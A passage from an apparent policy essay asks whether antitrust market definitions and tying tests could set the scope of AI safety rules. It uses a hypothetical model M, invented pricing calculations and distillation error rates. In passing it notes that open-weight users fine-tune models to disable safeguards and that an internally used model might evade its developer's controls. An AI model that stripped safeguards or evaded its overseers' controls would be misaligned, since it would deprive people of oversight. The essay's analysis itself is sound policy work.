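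The 1998 test makes it easier for the developer to argue that M and its hosting are one product. The developer needs only a plausible claim that M works better on its own computers than on a customer's, and it could say that it has tuned M to its chips or that it watches for misuse. A buyer without the weights can't run M elsewhere to show otherwise. Buyers in the D.C. Circuit case would have had to rewrite Windows code to make the combination themselves, but M's customers could rent computers and run the weights, as dozens of companies do with open-weight models, if the developer sold them the weights. A court might see the refusal to sell as an artificial obstacle, like rigging Windows to crash without its browser. But the test's deference to sellers would still favor the developer.

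According to *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), antitrust enforcement may depend on whether courts treat models, chips and cloud services separately or as one integrated stack. That question could affect cases such as a class action filed against Microsoft in October 2025, which alleged that the company's exclusive deal to provide OpenAI with cloud computing had restricted supply and raised the price of ChatGPT subscriptions.

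### The app, the suite and the adapter

The developer's argument is stronger for the assistant app. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what a working AI service needs besides a model: software that manages prompts and calls the model repeatedly, tools such as a web browser, a search system for current information, computers to run it all, and contractual guarantees. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that customers usually buy the whole service, and that publishing a model's weights transfers none of these other parts.

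Some customers nevertheless choose the app and the model separately. Programmers can use coding tools such as Cursor and Cline with models from several companies, and consumer apps such as Poe offer a choice of models. The app and the model are therefore probably two products under the separate-demand test. They are probably one product under the 1998 test, because the developer can say that it designed them for each other, and its customers can't rewrite either one.

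The result of the 1998 test for the office suite depends on the design of its drafting tool. If the tool is a chat window that opens beside the document, a customer could get the same thing by keeping a browser open, and the developer has done little more than bundle two products. If the tool can find a figure in last year's spreadsheet and put it into a letter with the right formatting, the integration has a benefit that buyers couldn't easily reproduce.

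The suite also fits badly into a single market. Some customers buy it for its spreadsheets and hardly notice the drafting tool, while others would cancel a chatbot subscription because of it. Stucke and Ezrachi (2025) argue that price tests tend to produce narrow markets. A narrow market for AI drafting tools would miss the developer's main advantage, that the customer already has its word processor open.

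The insurer's adapter has no price while the insurer uses it only for its own claims. If the insurer offered it to other insurers, they might want to get the adapter from the insurer and access to M from the developer, which would suggest two products. The adapter would still work only with M, but that would not necessarily make them one product. In Jefferson Parish, the Supreme Court treated anesthesia and surgery as separate products even though patients had no use for anesthesia without an operation.

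### A worked market calculation

An economist defining the market for API access to M might start by supposing that one company owned M and its closest rivals among closed models. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

The company sells 1,000 batches of a million tokens at $10 each. A batch costs $5 to supply, so the margin is 50% and the profit is $5,000. The company then raises the price by 5%, to $10.50, and earns $5.50 per batch. The critical loss is 9.1%, as in the earlier example with the same margin, but 12% of usage moves to companies that host open-weight models. The company sells 880 batches and earns a profit of $4,840, which is $160 less than before. The price rise is unprofitable, so closed models alone are too narrow a market, and the economist must add hosted open-weight models.

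In the second round, one company owns both the closed and the hosted models. If the hosts charge $1 per batch and make 20 cents on it, a company that raised the price of the closed models would keep the 120 departing batches but earn only $24 from them, so the rise would still cost it $136. But a profitable rise on one product is enough to make the group a market, and the company could raise the price of the hosted models instead. If the hosts sell 2,000 batches, their profit is $400. At $1.05 per batch the profit is 25 cents, so the company would make $450 even if a tenth of the hosted models' use disappeared.

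By these figures, the smallest market that contains M includes hosted open-weight models, but those models would also form a market without M. The market definition therefore depends on which product the economist starts from, and a safety rule provides no natural product to start from.

### Whether 12% is plausible

The result depends on the 12% loss, which is higher than standard pricing theory predicts. At a 50% margin, the theory predicts a loss of about 10% if one seller alone raises its price by 5%, and less if its closed rivals do the same. A 12% loss would mean that the closed models were already overpriced and their sellers would make more money by cutting prices.

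That could be true for a while after good open-weight models appear, since sellers of closed models seldom change their prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones. A customer's alternatives may therefore improve considerably before the seller of a closed model changes its price.

Published estimates suggest a smaller loss, but none measures the effect of a year-long price rise across closed models as a group. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price rise reduces use by about 1.1%, so a 5% rise would reduce it by about 5.5%, well below the critical loss. Their estimate comes from daily price differences between hosts of the same open-weight model. It may be too low for a price rise that lasts a year, because customers need time to move. It may also be too high for closed models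 as a group, because changing hosts is easier than changing models.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, reports that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a 5% price rise would reduce sales by about 0.3%. But the study compares different models, and better models tend to cost more. If customers pay extra for quality, price will seem to matter less than it does. This error can be large, since Demirer and colleagues' estimate of price sensitivity rose from 0.55 to 1.08 when they allowed for differences between models.

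Market shares seem to give only weak support to the opposite conclusion. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July, according to Taboga, but their use nearly tripled over the same period, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Other models mostly gained new use, and the figures don't show how much of it would otherwise have gone to the closed ones. The change in shares also didn't follow a 5% price rise. Lisk (2026), in a student paper at New York University, warns that OpenRouter covers only part of the market.

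Many customers have not switched models despite price gaps far larger than 5%. In December 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores but accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens used. Taboga attributes this partly to banks, hospitals and public authorities, which need audits, guarantees about where their data is kept, and a company they can hold liable. These customers might stay after a 5% price rise, but the test depends on the customers most ready to leave. Taboga reports that one startup, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

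In 2024 Susan Athey, formerly the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist, said that two or three open models of high enough quality could be enough to constrain the companies that charge for theirs. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) quote her in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* to argue against early intervention. Open models will reach that quality sooner for some tasks than others. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the models people used for translation averaged 0.32 on an index of ability, compared with 0.51 for programming. Open-weight models, including the one distilled from M, could therefore be in M's market for translation but not for difficult programming.

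### From a market to the scope of a rule

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use competition tests to decide which AI models a safety rule covers, so there are no settled arguments for or against doing so. The closest precedent is probably the exemption for closed models in the American export rule of January 2025. The exemption depended on what alternatives foreign buyers could get, but the rule did not define a market.

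The main difficulty is that two products can be good substitutes for a buyer but carry different hazards. In the worked example, M and hosted open-weight models belong in one market because customers move between them when prices change. An insurer that wants to summarise letters may be satisfied with either. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users who hold a model's weights can switch off its external filters, and that nobody can monitor all the copies. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

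A rule requiring labels on AI output could also work well for M's API and badly for an open-weight model in the same market. The provider of an API can add watermarks or other labels to everything its model produces. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that people who run a model on their own computers can leave such labels out, and that further training or editing the weights can remove any labelling built into the model. Hosts of open-weight models fall in between, because they can filter and label what passes through their computers, but their customers can take the same model elsewhere.

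Markets can also include products that are too harmless to regulate. If customers who need translation would accept a small model instead of M, the two compete for that work, even if the small model could not help anyone build a weapon. A rule that covered the whole market would burden the small model's developer for no benefit. The users who most concern regulators are also unlikely to affect how the market is defined. People who want help writing malicious code may account for a tiny part of a model's sales, and they care more about whether the model refuses than whether it costs 5% more.

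If the developer keeps M for its own staff, there is no price to raise. An economist could estimate one from what the developer would pay for a rival's model to do the same work, but this would measure M's value to the developer's engineers, not the danger that M might evade the developer's controls. The American state laws define a frontier model by its training compute, so they cover some risks of internal use without a price.

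#### A poor substitute with the same danger

Distillation reveals the opposite problem from the translation example. A distilled model may be too weak to compete with M for most of its customers and still carry one of M's dangerous abilities. Taboga gives a reason why this could happen. A model that learns by imitating another sees good examples of each step, but may not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it departs from the original's path with probability *ε* at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in a task of *T* steps is:

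1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If *ε* is 1%, the chance of a departure is about 10% in a task of ten steps and about 87% in a task of 200 steps. Companies that want M to work on a large program for hours would probably reject the distilled model, but someone who wants the answer to a single dangerous question would lose much less by using it. A test based on M's main customers would therefore put the distilled model outside M's market, although a safety rule should perhaps include it. The more a distilled model can correct its mistakes, the more the formula overstates the gap. Whether distillation also copies a particular dangerous ability depends on the outputs used for training.

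#### An advantage for the seller

The 1998 test would cause a different problem in a safety rule, because buyers of closed models can't combine the parts themselves. If the rule covered models sold separately but exempted those that were part of an integrated product, M's developer could build M into the office suite, point to one plausible benefit and claim the exemption. Deferring to sellers, as the 1998 judges did, makes less sense when the question is whether somebody has to test a model for dangerous abilities, because the weights are the same however the developer packages them.

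Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects to product regulation of AI more generally. He argues that a model's useful and harmful abilities largely share the same roots, so the knowledge and teaching skill that help a child can also help a criminal. Separating the tutoring app from the rest of M therefore doesn't separate the harmful abilities from the useful ones. This is a strong argument for examining the model as well as the app, but some hazards, such as a missing age check, come from the app, and a product rule can address those.

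### Where demand evidence could help

Competition evidence may still help detect products that a company has merely renamed. Suppose the developer withdraws M and releases the same weights under another name, claiming that the new product needs no safety report because it is only a writing tool. If M's programmers, translators and chatbot makers all move to it within days, the claim is hard to believe. The developer has less control over its customers' choices than over a trademark or a version number, both of which affected what the 2002 Windows judgment covered.

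Demirer and colleagues observed a similar pattern when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models lost little. But Claude 3.7 was a more capable model, not a renamed one. Customers can treat two versions as the same purchase even when the risks have changed. Evidence of switching can therefore help expose a false claim that a product is new, but it can't show that an old safety report is still adequate. A regulator with access to the weights can compare them, and under a rule that covers the whole developer, a new name may make no difference.

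Substitution is more useful for predicting where people will go when a rule covers only one form of a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models without other measures would push demand towards less visible and less governed services, including APIs in other countries. It cites signs that this is happening but does not measure how many people would move. Use can also move in the other direction. In the invented example, a safety rule that raised the price of closed APIs by 5% would move 12% of their use to hosts of open-weight models. If those hosts had no filters, the rule would make 88% of the original use safer and the rest probably less safe.

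A regulator that expected this could extend the rule to hosts, or decide that the benefit to the 88% was worth the loss. It would need to know who moved as well as how many, because a few malicious users could matter more than thousands of insurers. It would also have to consider refusals separately from prices, because a customer whose request the model blocks has more reason to leave than one who pays 5% more. A filter could therefore drive away a much larger share of customers than the price figures suggest, at least among those whose requests it blocks.

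Safety limits can affect competition. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model while competing with some of the customers who buy it. The company may gain by giving those customers worse service. It may also restrict its most capable model to approved customers for safety reasons, and the paper argues that authorities should treat this as potentially legitimate and distinguish it from an attempt to exclude rivals. Because the analysis assumes that all rivals are alike, it can help authorities choose what evidence to collect but is not enough to decide a case. For M, that evidence would include whether the developer applied the same safety conditions to its own app as to competing apps that use the API.

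Developers can also substitute one way of building a product for another, such as training a larger model or having a smaller one use more computing power on each question. A study of customers would not detect this. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a rule applied only to training and one applied only to use give comparable coverage if the regulated activity mostly happens at the stage the rule covers and developers have limited ability to shift computing between stages. If M's developer could match M's results with a model trained just below a compute threshold, customers might not notice the change, but a rule based on that threshold would no longer cover the model they were using.
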